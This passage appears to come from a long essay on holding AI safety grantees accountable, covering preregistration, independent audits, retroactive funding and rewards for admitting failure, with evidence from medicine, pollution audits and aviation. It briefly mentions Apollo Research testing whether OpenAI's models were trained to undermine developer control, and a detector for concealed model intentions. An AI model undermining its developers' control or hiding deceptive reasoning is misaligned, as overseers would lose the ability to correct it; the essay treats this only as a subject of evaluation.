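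The forecasts deserve moderate trust. FutureSearch wants to sell the service, contacted none of the applicants, and claims that its forecaster beats every leading off-the-shelf AI agent on thousands of other questions. It also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent. Claude's estimate of ControlAI's chance without a donation was 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's forecaster, after accepting the group's own supporter count. Its estimate for the GPAI Policy Lab was 28% rather than 11%, partly because it found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, which FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. That 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that $2.47 million was supposed to add.

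Nobody can score the forecasts until the end of 2028, and nobody can ever observe the effect of a donation on any one group, because the donor either gives or doesn't. With many proposals, a funder could check whether events forecast at 30% happened 30% of the time among the groups it funded, and separately among those it turned down.

### Paying only when conditions hold

A funder can also make funding depend on the recorded events. The largest recent example is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit founded by researchers from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

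Both conditions concern inputs. Hiring good people shows that Resolution can spend the money, and a need for computing power shows that it has something to spend it on, but neither shows progress toward aligning an AI system. The conditions still protect the funder from paying for 80 researchers when the group can find only 30 good ones.

They can also be gamed. A group that wants the second payment can hire a little faster than its standards allow. It also knows its computing needs better than the funder does and, as with the S-process, gains by exaggerating how much it could use.

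Making payments conditional on research results would create a worse temptation. Suppose the funder of the group of ten pays $2.4 million at the start and the other $1.6 million only if the detector passes its test. If the group has a 35% chance of passing, the expected value of the second payment is $560,000. If it picks an easier question, with a 90% chance of a good result, the expected value rises to $1.44 million. The group would therefore expect to gain $880,000 by avoiding the hard problem. Resolution also says that it may find evidence of why alignment is hard, which could be among its most valuable results. A payment for success would penalize that finding.

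It is better for the funder to release the second payment once the outside lab has tested the detector on the 40 models, whatever the score. If the detector passes, the money goes to the next step in the chain. If it fails, the group has three months to register a new plan for the money. The group then gains nothing by choosing an easy test and has less reason to hide a failure. But the funder may have to fund a group it no longer believes in for another year, so it should keep the right to refuse a weak new plan.

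Resolution hopes to raise money from more funders once it has shown success with partly automated alignment research. It could register now what would count as success. Otherwise each new funder will have to decide that with Resolution's help after seeing the results.

### What registration has done in science

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials from before 2000 had registered its main outcome in advance, and 17 found a benefit on that outcome. All 25 trials from 2000 on had registered theirs, and 2 found a benefit.

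Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, their researchers could have presented that outcome as the main result, and the success rate would have looked much as it did before 2000. That would be like the group of ten presenting its easy papers as the plan. But Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes any new treatment look less impressive, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

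Other medical comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a study of trials in medical journals, found that 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones reported favorable findings, although only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that, among trials of new cancer drugs, registered ones favored the drug at least as often as the others. One possible explanation is that companies register trials early when they expect them to go well.

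*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with *registered reports*, for which a journal decides whether to publish based on the question and methods, before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Less selective reporting is a plausible reason for the difference, though researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

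Registration without that promise seems to have less effect. *Preregistration in practice* cites two other psychology comparisons, in which the share of positive results was 64% in registered studies versus 79% in unregistered ones, and 48% versus 66%. Both comparisons counted registered reports among the registered studies. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports a negligible difference in sports science, where more than two-thirds of the registered studies reported a hypothesis that wasn't in the registration. Only 28% of the autism studies in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* followed the plan or disclosed every departure from it.

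*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. Trials that were only registered showed as many signs as unregistered trials, while those that also had a detailed analysis plan registered showed fewer.

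In an earlier version (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022), the share of near-threshold results that fell just on the significant side was about ten percentage points lower when researchers had registered a full plan. Journals were 1.38 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there was only a registration. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. The main analysis also counted any trial registered before it ended, and only 29 of 314 articles had registered before their trial began.

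This suggests that a grant program would gain very little from keeping a one-page theory of change on file. A detailed plan might help if somebody compares it with the results, and it would probably help most if the funder has promised not to punish grantees for bad results.

The evidence concerns what researchers report, so it applies best to misreporting and is almost no help in judging whether they work on harder problems. Machine learning, where much alignment research takes place, seems to have the same reporting problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to fluid-related equations. In 93% of the articles, the authors claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

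### Plans in a field that changes within months

Shevin and Johnson (2026), in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty*, argue that theories of change treat society like a machine in which doing one thing reliably causes another. Funders set targets as if conditions were stable, so when conditions change, grantees are left pursuing goals that no longer fit. Shevin and Johnson would keep goals but renegotiate them as events unfold.

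A rigid plan would serve AI safety badly. If a company released a model that no longer wrote out its reasoning, a detector that relied on reading that reasoning could immediately become useless. A group that kept developing the detector to protect its registered prediction would waste a year.

But their own standard of success is the quality of the relationships among funders, grantees and communities, which they describe as something people feel more readily than they understand. No outsider could check whether a grantee had met this standard, and the grantees who did best under it would probably be those who got on best with the grantmaker.

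Dated amendments let a group change its plan while leaving a record to check. The timing of a change matters because researchers may decide to depart from a plan only after seeing the results. For this reason, *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), a paper on statistical methods, treats departures as selective reporting. Its statistical corrections need far more data than a grant produces. A funder can use a simpler rule that lets the group amend a step freely until the outside lab opens the test models, and only add an explanation after that.

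An amendment shouldn't erase the old prediction. Suppose the group says 35% in January 2027, cuts that to 15% at the end of September after the new model appears, and the detector fails in December. If only the latest number counted, the group would score 0.02, and groups would have an incentive to make bold claims in January and correct them just before the deadline. Weighting each prediction's score by how long the prediction stood gives (9 × 0.1225 + 3 × 0.0225) / 12, or about 0.10. The group gets some credit for correcting itself but is still penalized for the nine months in which the funder relied on 35%.

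An old plan without amendments can also mislead donors. Timaeus posted its funding proposal in mid-2024 and then merged into Resolution, but FutureSearch's sweep still picked up the proposal as open in July 2026. The forecaster estimated that a donation would have only three points of effect, largely because the researchers now had far more money from elsewhere. Donors would have learned this from one dated line added to the proposal.

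A funder could also ask the group to register its next six months precisely and later steps roughly, then add detail every six months. Brodeur and colleagues point out that writing plans is the greatest burden for researchers with the least time and help. If two people each spent a week on every registration, the group of ten would spend just under 1% of its working time on two registrations a year. A lone researcher who needed a week for each would spend about 4%.

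## Independent audits after the work is done

A registered plan protects a funder only if somebody later compares it with what happened. The grantee and the grantmaker can both do this, but the grantee wants a renewal and the grantmaker recommended the grant. A *retrospective audit* is a check of what a grantee claimed and achieved, done after the work is finished by someone with no stake in the result.

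An auditor can check facts, such as whether a briefing took place, or judge counterfactual impact, such as whether the briefing changed a law. Judging impact is much harder, and a funder that mixes the two may punish an honest group based on an auditor's guess.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the funder wants to audit the hypothetical group of ten after its two-year, $4 million grant. The audit has seven steps:

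1. *Draw the sample.* When it makes its grants, the funder announces what share it will audit. It picks the grants by public lottery after the work ends, so that groups can't prepare for a known visit, as vendors did in the Chilean fish markets.
2. *Choose and pay the auditor.* The funder keeps a pool of auditors, draws one who has no ties to the group, and pays a flat fee that doesn't depend on the findings.
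3. *Get access.* The grant agreement entitles the auditor to calendars, experiment logs, unpublished results and conversations with current and former staff.
4. *Verify claims.* The auditor lists the claims in the final report and the registered plan, and checks a random selection.
5. *Estimate counterfactual impact.* The auditor writes down a range for what would have happened without the grant, with reasons.
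6. *Let the grantee answer.* The group has two or three weeks to correct errors, and its reply goes into the report unedited.
7. *Publish.* The funder releases the report, minus any confidential or dangerous details.

The fourth step can take little work. In an earlier example, the group listed 40 briefings in its renewal application, but 15 were just chats at receptions. An auditor who asks the congressional offices about five entries picked at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one of the 15. If the offices' memories are poor and the auditor recognizes an inflated entry only half the time, the chance of catching at least one is still 65%.

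Each factual question has a harder one behind it:

| Claim | Factual check | Question about impact |
|---|---|---|
| Staff held 40 briefings | Ask five offices picked at random | Did any office act differently afterwards? |
| A bill contains the group's clause | Compare dated drafts | Would the clause be there anyway? |
| The detector caught 17 of 20 deceptive models | Run it on new models | Would another lab have built it? |
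| Six trainees work in AI safety | Ask their employers | How many would have entered the field anyway? |

Suppose two auditors agree that the group proposed the clause first and that three other organizations asked for it later. One thinks there was an 80% chance that the bill would have contained the clause without the group, and the other thinks 40%. The first therefore gives the group 20% of the credit for the clause, and the second gives it 60%. Their estimates differ by a factor of three, and they can't resolve the difference by checking documents.

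A funder can narrow disagreements about how much difference its grants made by following up with applicants who just missed getting one. If most of them did the work with other money, the grants probably made less difference than the grantees think. This works better for training programs and small research projects, which have many similar applicants, than for an advocacy group with no close equivalent.

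### How many grants to audit

An audit can discourage overstatement in grants that the auditor never looks at. Suppose a group can gain G by overstating its results. The funder audits a share p of its grants, an audit catches an overstatement with probability q, and a group that is caught loses L. Overstating pays G on average and costs p·q·L, so a group that cares only about money will be honest if:

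p·q·L > G

Suppose G is $200,000, L is $1 million and q is 0.6. Then p must be more than 0.2/0.6, so the funder has to audit more than a third of its grants, or at least 11 out of 30.

| Change | Share of grants to audit |
|---|---|
| None (G = $200,000, L = $1 million, q = 0.6) | 33% |
| Better auditors (q = 0.9) | 22% |
| Larger loss (L = $2 million) | 17% |
| Funder forgives half of those it catches | 67% |
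| Weak auditors (q = 0.2) | 100% |

The funder needs p·q, the chance that it audits a grant and catches an overstatement, to exceed 0.2. It can do this with many shallow checks or a few deep ones. Suppose a full audit takes 16 days and catches 60% of overstatements, while a quick check takes three days and catches 30%. Fully auditing a third of the grants takes an average of about five days per grant funded, while quickly checking two-thirds of them takes two days and deters overstatement equally well. Full audits are still necessary for learning about impact, but a funder that mainly wants honest reports should check a few claims in most grants.

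The fourth row may be the most realistic, since grantmakers may be as reluctant as school principals to harshly judge people they work with. The funder might later back down, so it could commit itself in the grant agreement, for instance by promising to publish every confirmed misstatement.

A large L can also hurt honest groups. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse an honest group 5% of the time. Honesty then saves a group less, so the funder must audit 36% of its grants instead of 33%, and each honest group can expect to lose about $18,000 to false accusations. Auditors will be wrong far more often when judging impact than when checking a calendar, so funders should impose heavy penalties only for false statements of fact.

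The condition also doesn't help much against effort shifting. Effort shifting requires no lie, so q is zero and no audit rate will deter it. An auditor can catch it only by comparing the group's papers with the registered plan. The condition doesn't hold for a group that expects to close either, because such a group has little left to lose.

### The Gujarat trial

Auditors can also be tempted to misreport, especially if the audited party can hire someone else next year. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

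Since 1996, Gujarat's dirtier factories have had to submit an annual pollution audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. In the trial, factories that kept this arrangement reported paying about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost around $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

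- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the worst quarter $700, so the average fee was still $900.

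Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system to measure cheating. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 41% met the limit and only 19% were in that range.

Across all pollutants, old-style audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

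Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. Hiring more honest auditors therefore can't explain the result.

The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 0.14 with the most extreme readings capped. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of factories meeting the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when a factory exceeded it by less than 50%. In the deterrence condition, q rose for everyone, but L was large only for the worst offenders.

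Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They tested the four parts as a package, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though every auditor in the reformed system got it at the same time. The trial was also too short to show whether engineers and auditors would eventually have colluded.

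About 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty ones skipped audits under the old system. A funder should therefore treat a group that refuses an audit as if it had failed one.

The first three parts of the reform would transfer easily to AI safety grants, but the accuracy bonus would transfer only to factual checks. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two auditors who judge the same research may honestly disagree. If the funder paid auditors for agreeing with each other, they would learn to guess the conventional opinion, and unusual projects would suffer.

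### Road audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken tested how people behave when they expect an audit. He studied road projects in 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network he belongs to. Engineers independently estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and Olken measured the missing money as the gap between their estimate and the village's official accounts.

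Government auditors normally checked 4% of such projects. Olken had the government tell some villages it would certainly audit their projects, and missing spending there fell by eight percentage points. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that this saving more than paid for the audits. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and had little effect on average.

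The split between wages and materials makes sense if villagers knew whether they had been paid but couldn't tell how much gravel was in the road. Informal monitoring among AI safety groups may have the same limits. An organization will notice when another takes credit for its clause in a bill. It is less likely to notice that a research group spent a year on an easy question, because outsiders lost nothing they could see.

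These audits worked because the people being audited had been warned. A funder that decides in 2027 to audit its 2025 grants may learn something, but it can't change what the grantees did in 2025. Audits deter gaming only if the funder announces them before the work begins.

Both trials were randomized and involved real money, so they are strong evidence that audits reduce misreporting. But the auditors checked gravel and smoke, which an engineer can measure, so the trials don't show that auditors can judge whether a road was worth building.

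### Audits of AI safety grants

Sempere (2021), an outsider, publicly reported in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* on how two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, from November 2018 and April 2019, had turned out. Each grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two forums where people in the field publish, and mostly relied on what he found there, aiming to get most of the value with a fraction of the effort.

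| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Including those, he could not or would not judge 11 of the 28 grants, which made up 48% of the money.

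Sempere first assumed that grantees with nothing online had achieved nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An audit that relies on public information would therefore favor groups that publicize themselves, which is another form of polishing.

One of his two published examples shows how quickly an audit comes to depend on guesses. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after sharing the credit with Miles's other supporters. He rated the grant more successful than expected. But he wrote that the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change,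 which he couldn't measure.

The other example was a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow. Much of the evidence was an account Sempere requested from the organizer, who said the grant had kept the center going until 2020. The organizer had the strongest interest in this claim about counterfactual impact, but an audit on a small budget often can't replace it.

When the fund made these grants, nobody recorded what "as expected" would mean, so Sempere had to reconstruct the expectations from the fund's explanations, some of which he found opaque. Predictions registered in advance would have given him a firmer basis for judging the results.

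He gave some of the fund's managers a fuller version that assessed each grantee, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it because he thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks and a wrong verdict could do them disproportionate harm. That is a good reason to protect a lone researcher with a small grant, but a much weaker one to protect an organization with a $4 million grant, which can answer its critics and is likely to ask other donors for money.

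The fund later commissioned its own retrospective evaluations. One of its managers agreed publicly that it should have more of them, but said the fund had been unhappy with the results so far, without explaining what was wrong. He thought the work should be a priority and wanted evaluators to cover areas including technical research, governance and grants that pay people to learn new skills. The fund meant to hire outside groups to reduce bias, though probably from within the effective altruism movement, whose members already understand its grantees and how they measure success.

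Arb Research, a consultancy, evaluated AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program in which newcomers join small research teams. The camp's organizers paid for the evaluation. Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. Arb surveyed former participants, many of whom liked the program and now work in the field, and planned to ask the most successful ones how much the camp had mattered to them.

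That figure depends heavily on how many of the researchers counted would have entered the field anyway. If half would have, the real cost was $24,000 to $60,000 per additional researcher. Former participants are the best source on this, but they may overrate a program they enjoyed, and those who left the field are less likely to answer a survey.

One critic argued that a count of new researchers is of little use because a few researchers account for most of the value of research. He thought evaluators should instead add up the research that participants go on to produce. He found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list, although the latest camp had 52 participants. The organizers replied that the list covered only work done at the camp, and that the program exists to train people whose important papers come later.

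A good audit may not justify a renewal, because it is weak evidence about the future of a project that has changed, as the camp had. A person who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund felt good about the fund's earlier grants to it, but he was unimpressed by most of the research leaders and topics in the next round and recommended against funding it.

Such evaluations can be inexpensive. Longterm Wiki's *16 days of research consulting services to help AI Safety Support* (2026), a copy of an entry in a public grants database, records a payment of $5,930 in January 2023, about $370 a day, for help evaluating one field-building organization. An auditor who can judge alignment research would cost more, but even at $2,000 a day, 16 days would cost $32,000, or 0.8% of the grant to the group of ten.

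This direct evidence is thin. It shows that outsiders can review AI safety grants cheaply and that some funders want them to. Nobody has compared grantees who expected an audit with grantees who didn't, so there is no evidence in this field on whether audits deter gaming.

### Auditors who know the grantees

One of Arb's two leaders had taken part in early camps. To stay neutral, the other gave the main role to a colleague with no connection to the program. The camp's organizers said they had asked for an honest assessment and hadn't tried to influence it.

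A skeptic answered that people can very rarely publish strongly negative findings about whoever is paying them. One of the organizers replied that the payment was a one-off, so Arb had no further contract to lose. The skeptic thought this helped only a little, because evaluators feel indebted to their clients, will meet them again, and want to attract new ones. The Gujarat results support the skeptic's general point but give no reason to think this assessment was biased.

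Paying auditors from a central fund keeps them from feeling obliged to the grantee, but in AI safety it could make them feel obliged to the funder instead. If Coefficient Giving paid for audits of its own grants, the auditor would know that repeated bad verdicts would embarrass the largest donor in the field. Several funders could pool their money and let an outside body assign the auditors, so that no single funder could drop an auditor for reporting unfavorable findings.

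Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial, while AI safety has few qualified people without ties to the groups they would audit. Conflicts of interest kept Sempere from evaluating five of 28 grants. A rule that excluded every acquaintance could leave a prominent group with no auditor.

It helps to separate checking a group's claims from judging its impact. An auditor who knows nothing about alignment can phone congressional offices, compare drafts of a bill and confirm where trainees work, and a machine-learning researcher from outside the field can run a detector on new models. Only judging impact requires someone who knows the field. The funder can ask two such people to write separate estimates before they talk, and one of them could come from a rival school of thought. The group can answer a rival's unfair criticisms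 in its reply, but the funder may never learn of a criticism that a friendly reviewer leaves out.

Funders can also check the auditors' work. In Gujarat, the second visits covered a fifth of the readings. An AI safety funder with 11 audits a year could have a second auditor repeat the factual part of two or three of them.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI as a model contract

Access and publication rights determine how much an auditor can reveal, and AI companies have been negotiating these terms with outside evaluators for years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), part of a questionnaire for AI companies, lists several arrangements. In the least restrictive, evaluators may publish without the company's approval once the model is out. In others, the company promises to reprint an independent report in full, or evaluators publish after the company has reviewed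 and possibly redacted the text. In the most restrictive, the company reviews the report and publishes it itself.

A detailed recent example dates from November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is a nonprofit-style safety evaluator whose six-person team will spend four months inside the company. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms that Apollo announced, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a report on the access terms. Many of them would suit a grant audit with some changes:

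| Apollo's terms at OpenAI | Version for a grant audit |
|---|---|
| Apollo publishes two reports with its methods, conclusions and limits, including questions it couldn't assess | Keep |
| OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Keep, and let the funder read the uncut report |
| Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Keep |
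| Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently; it may disclose a refusal | Let the auditor pass on staff statements to the funder without the grantee's approval |
| OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo may suggest names | Let the auditor choose, and include former staff |
| Access covers agreed claims, models and periods | Let the auditor add claims that come up during the audit |

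The rule about refusals is especially useful because it lets an auditor report that a group withheld evidence and which conclusions this weakens. A group may have a good reason to withhold something, such as a method for making a model deceptive, and an auditor can't always tell a good reason from a pretext. When the auditor reports the refusal, the group loses some credibility and readers can judge for themselves.

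The last three terms favor the company. OpenAI also picked its own assessors, as the factories did in Gujarat's old system. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the assessors' access as deep and says they will see some of the internal resources its researchers use. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match a rival's promise of employee-like access, and Mowshowitz points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but the published terms are consistent with their complaint.

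A funder has an advantage over Apollo because it can write the auditor's rights into the grant before paying. A group that wants $4 million will accept terms before the grant that it would resist after a bad year. A dominant funder could use this power to demand too much, so the contract should also protect the grantee by limiting what the auditor may copy, keeping staff complaints anonymous, and guaranteeing its right of reply.

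### Replication as an audit

An outside team can audit research by repeating it, at any of three levels. Running the group's own code on its data catches errors and false numbers. Rebuilding the experiment from the paper shows whether the description is complete. Trying the method on new models shows whether the result holds outside the cases the group chose.

In 2015, a large collaboration of psychologists published repeats of 100 studies, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A similar project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but finished only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out details and some of the original researchers didn't help. The access clause in a grant should therefore require a group to keep its code, data and trained models in a form that others can use.

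Much alignment research should be easier to repeat than cancer biology, because it runs on computers. For the group of ten, an outside researcher might rerun the detector in a few days and test it on new models in a few weeks. But work on the largest models may be repeatable only by the companies that own them.

Replication is good at catching misreporting but bad at catching effort shifting. The four easy papers from the earlier example would probably all replicate, perhaps more reliably than an honest attempt at the hard problem. If the funder counted successful replications, researchers would choose safer questions. The funder should use replication to decide whether a result is true, and have someone who has read the registered plan decide whether it matters.

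### Paying after the results are in

*Retroactive funding* makes payment depend directly on the audit. The funder promises to pay for valuable work once it exists, and people who believe in a project fund it until then. In one version, the group sells *impact certificates*, which are claims to the credit for its work. Investors buy them early and hope that a charitable funder will later buy them at a higher price. A prize is a simpler version with no investors.

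In the earlier chain of predictions, the group had a 30% chance of producing a working detector. To break even on average, an investor who covered its $4 million budget would need a payment of about $13.4 million for success. The funder pays nothing for failures, and the investor has a strong reason to investigate the group beforehand.

The design also makes much more money depend on the result. Suppose the funder audits every claim to the $13.4 million and catches 60% of false ones, and a group that is caught gets nothing and loses a further $1 million. A group with a failed detector would still gain about $4.8 million on average by claiming success. The auditor would have to catch more than 93% of false claims to make cheating unprofitable. Retroactive funding therefore suits results that are easy to verify, such as a detector that passes a sealed test, and is a poor fit for policy work.

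Retroactive funders also can't charge investors for harm. A project might have a 30% chance of doing $10 million worth of good and a 30% chance of doing $15 million worth of damage, perhaps by publishing a technique that makes dangerous models easier to build. On average, it would do $1.5 million of net harm. But a retroactive funder would pay up to $10 million if it went well and nothing if it went badly, so investors could expect up to $3 million in income on average. Funders can reduce this problem by refusing to buy work that looked reckless when it began, which requires a dated record of what people knew then.

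Trials have been small or in fields far from AI safety. In 2015, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had developed the idea of impact certificates, and Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects in an experiment called the Impact Purchase. It was too small to show whether the prospect of selling a certificate changes what people work on.

Optimism, a blockchain network, has spent much more. It gave $1 million to 58 software and education projects in its first retroactive round in 2021, and 30 million of its own tokens to 501 projects in its third, which ended in early 2024. Panels of voters decided which projects got the money. Judging hundreds of projects in one round leaves little time for each, and in a later round voters chose measures of software use instead of individual projects. This made the decisions quicker, but grantees can inflate that kind of measure. The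 rounds had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the money led to better work.

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse, because such tasks might reveal dangerous trends. The judges awarded 11 of the smallest prizes and none of the larger ones, which suggests that judges can withhold money when results disappoint them. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 winning tasks on larger models and found that only four still showed the pattern. The prizewinners had reported their results accurately, but the judges had paid before anyone could know whether the results would hold for larger models.

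## Rewarding candid reports of failure

Funders can use audits to find failures that grantees have kept quiet. They can also reward grantees for reporting failures themselves, which gets funders the information sooner and from the people who know most. The size of the reward needed depends on what a grantee expects to gain by saying nothing.

### What an admission has to be worth

Suppose the detector fails its test in December 2027, and the group of ten wants another $4 million for two more years. If the group hides the failure, there is a 20% chance that the funder finds out and gives it nothing. Otherwise, it has a 70% chance of renewal. Hiding the failure is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of a renewal, or $2.24 million on average. A group that cares only about money will admit the failure only if admitting it is worth at least that much. If the funder had no chance of finding out, admitting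 it would have to be worth at least 70% of a renewal.

In general, disclosure pays if:

v ≥ r(1 − c)

Here v is the value of admitting a failure, r is the chance of renewal for a group that hides one, and c is the chance that the funder finds out. A funder would reach a c of about 20% by fully auditing a third of its grants and catching 60% of the overstatements in them.

If the funder renews 30% of the groups that admit a failure, admitting one lowers a group's chance of renewal by 26 percentage points compared with hiding it. That is an expected loss of $1.04 million. To close that gap through detection alone, the funder would have to catch about 57% of hidden failures.

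Most people in the field would also give up something to avoid misleading a funder. If this group would give up a tenth of a renewal to stay honest, the threshold falls from 56% to 46%. But a funder can't see how scrupulous a group is, and it most needs to persuade the least scrupulous ones.

### Ways to raise the value of candor

A *wind-down grant* gives a group that has admitted failure money to finish up, publish what it learned and look for other work. Six months at the group's current budget would cost $1 million, a quarter of a two-year renewal. If the group has a 30% chance of renewal and gets a wind-down grant otherwise, admitting the failure is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5% of a renewal. A nine-month grant would raise that to just over 56%. A shorter one may be enough in practice, since staff probably value their first months of security more than the last months of a renewal.

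The table compares several offers, with the funder finding out about 20% of hidden failures:

| Offer | Admitting is worth | Hiding is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of renewal after an admission | 30% | 56% |
| The same, plus a $100,000 premium | 32.5% | 56% |
| The same, plus a six-month wind-down for groups that admit failure | 47.5% | 56% |
| The same, plus a six-month wind-down for every group that loses its grant | 47.5% | 67% |
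| The same, plus a nine-month wind-down for groups that admit failure | 56.3% | 56% |
| A confidential report that the grantmaker never sees | 56% | 56% |

The fourth row shows that giving transition funding to every group a funder drops can discourage candor, because it makes hiding failures safer. A funder that wants to protect the groups it drops could still refuse this funding to those it has caught hiding failures.

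An *approved change of direction* helps when a group learns of its failure early. If the group of ten realizes after one year that the detector can't work, it still has $2 million to spend. If the funder would take back the unspent money, the group has a reason to spend another year on the failed project. Letting the group propose a new use for the money gets the funder a year of better work at the same cost. A stopping rule in the registered plan leaves the group less to decide about when to stop.

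A *separate report* goes to someone who passes on the lesson without naming the group. Reporting a failure this way neither helps nor hurts the group's application, so even a small reward would make it worthwhile. But the grantmaker still doesn't know which project failed, so the funder may renew it. The group's identity would also be hard to hide, since anyone who follows the field could guess, for example, which group had built a detector for concealed intentions.

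A *premium for verified negative results* pays the group once an outsider confirms that the idea fails. It is far too small to make up for a lost renewal, so it works best alongside one of the other offers.

### Immunity for pilots

US aviation has the longest experience with a funder-like authority promising not to punish people who report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried this in 1968 by granting immunity to pilots and controllers who reported near midair collisions. It ended the policy on December 31, 1971, because later reports had only confirmed what it had learned from the first year's, according to the agency chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

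The Federal Aviation Administration began a broader safety reporting program in April 1975. That August, it arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. Linda Connell, who directed the system, told General Aviation News (2012) that immunity was "the big incentive" and that asking people to speak openly and then prosecuting them would have doomed the program.

The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes identifying details from each report and sends back a dated strip as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if all of these hold:

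- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The agency has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and forwards any that arrive with the names attached.

A pilot who files a report loses a little time and gains protection in case the agency finds out some other way. Filing doesn't make the agency more likely to find out. The group of ten is in a much worse position if it has to confess to the grantmaker who decides on its renewal.

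The number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Immunity may have encouraged candor, but the increase doesn't establish that it did, because the program also became better known and there was no comparable group of pilots without immunity.

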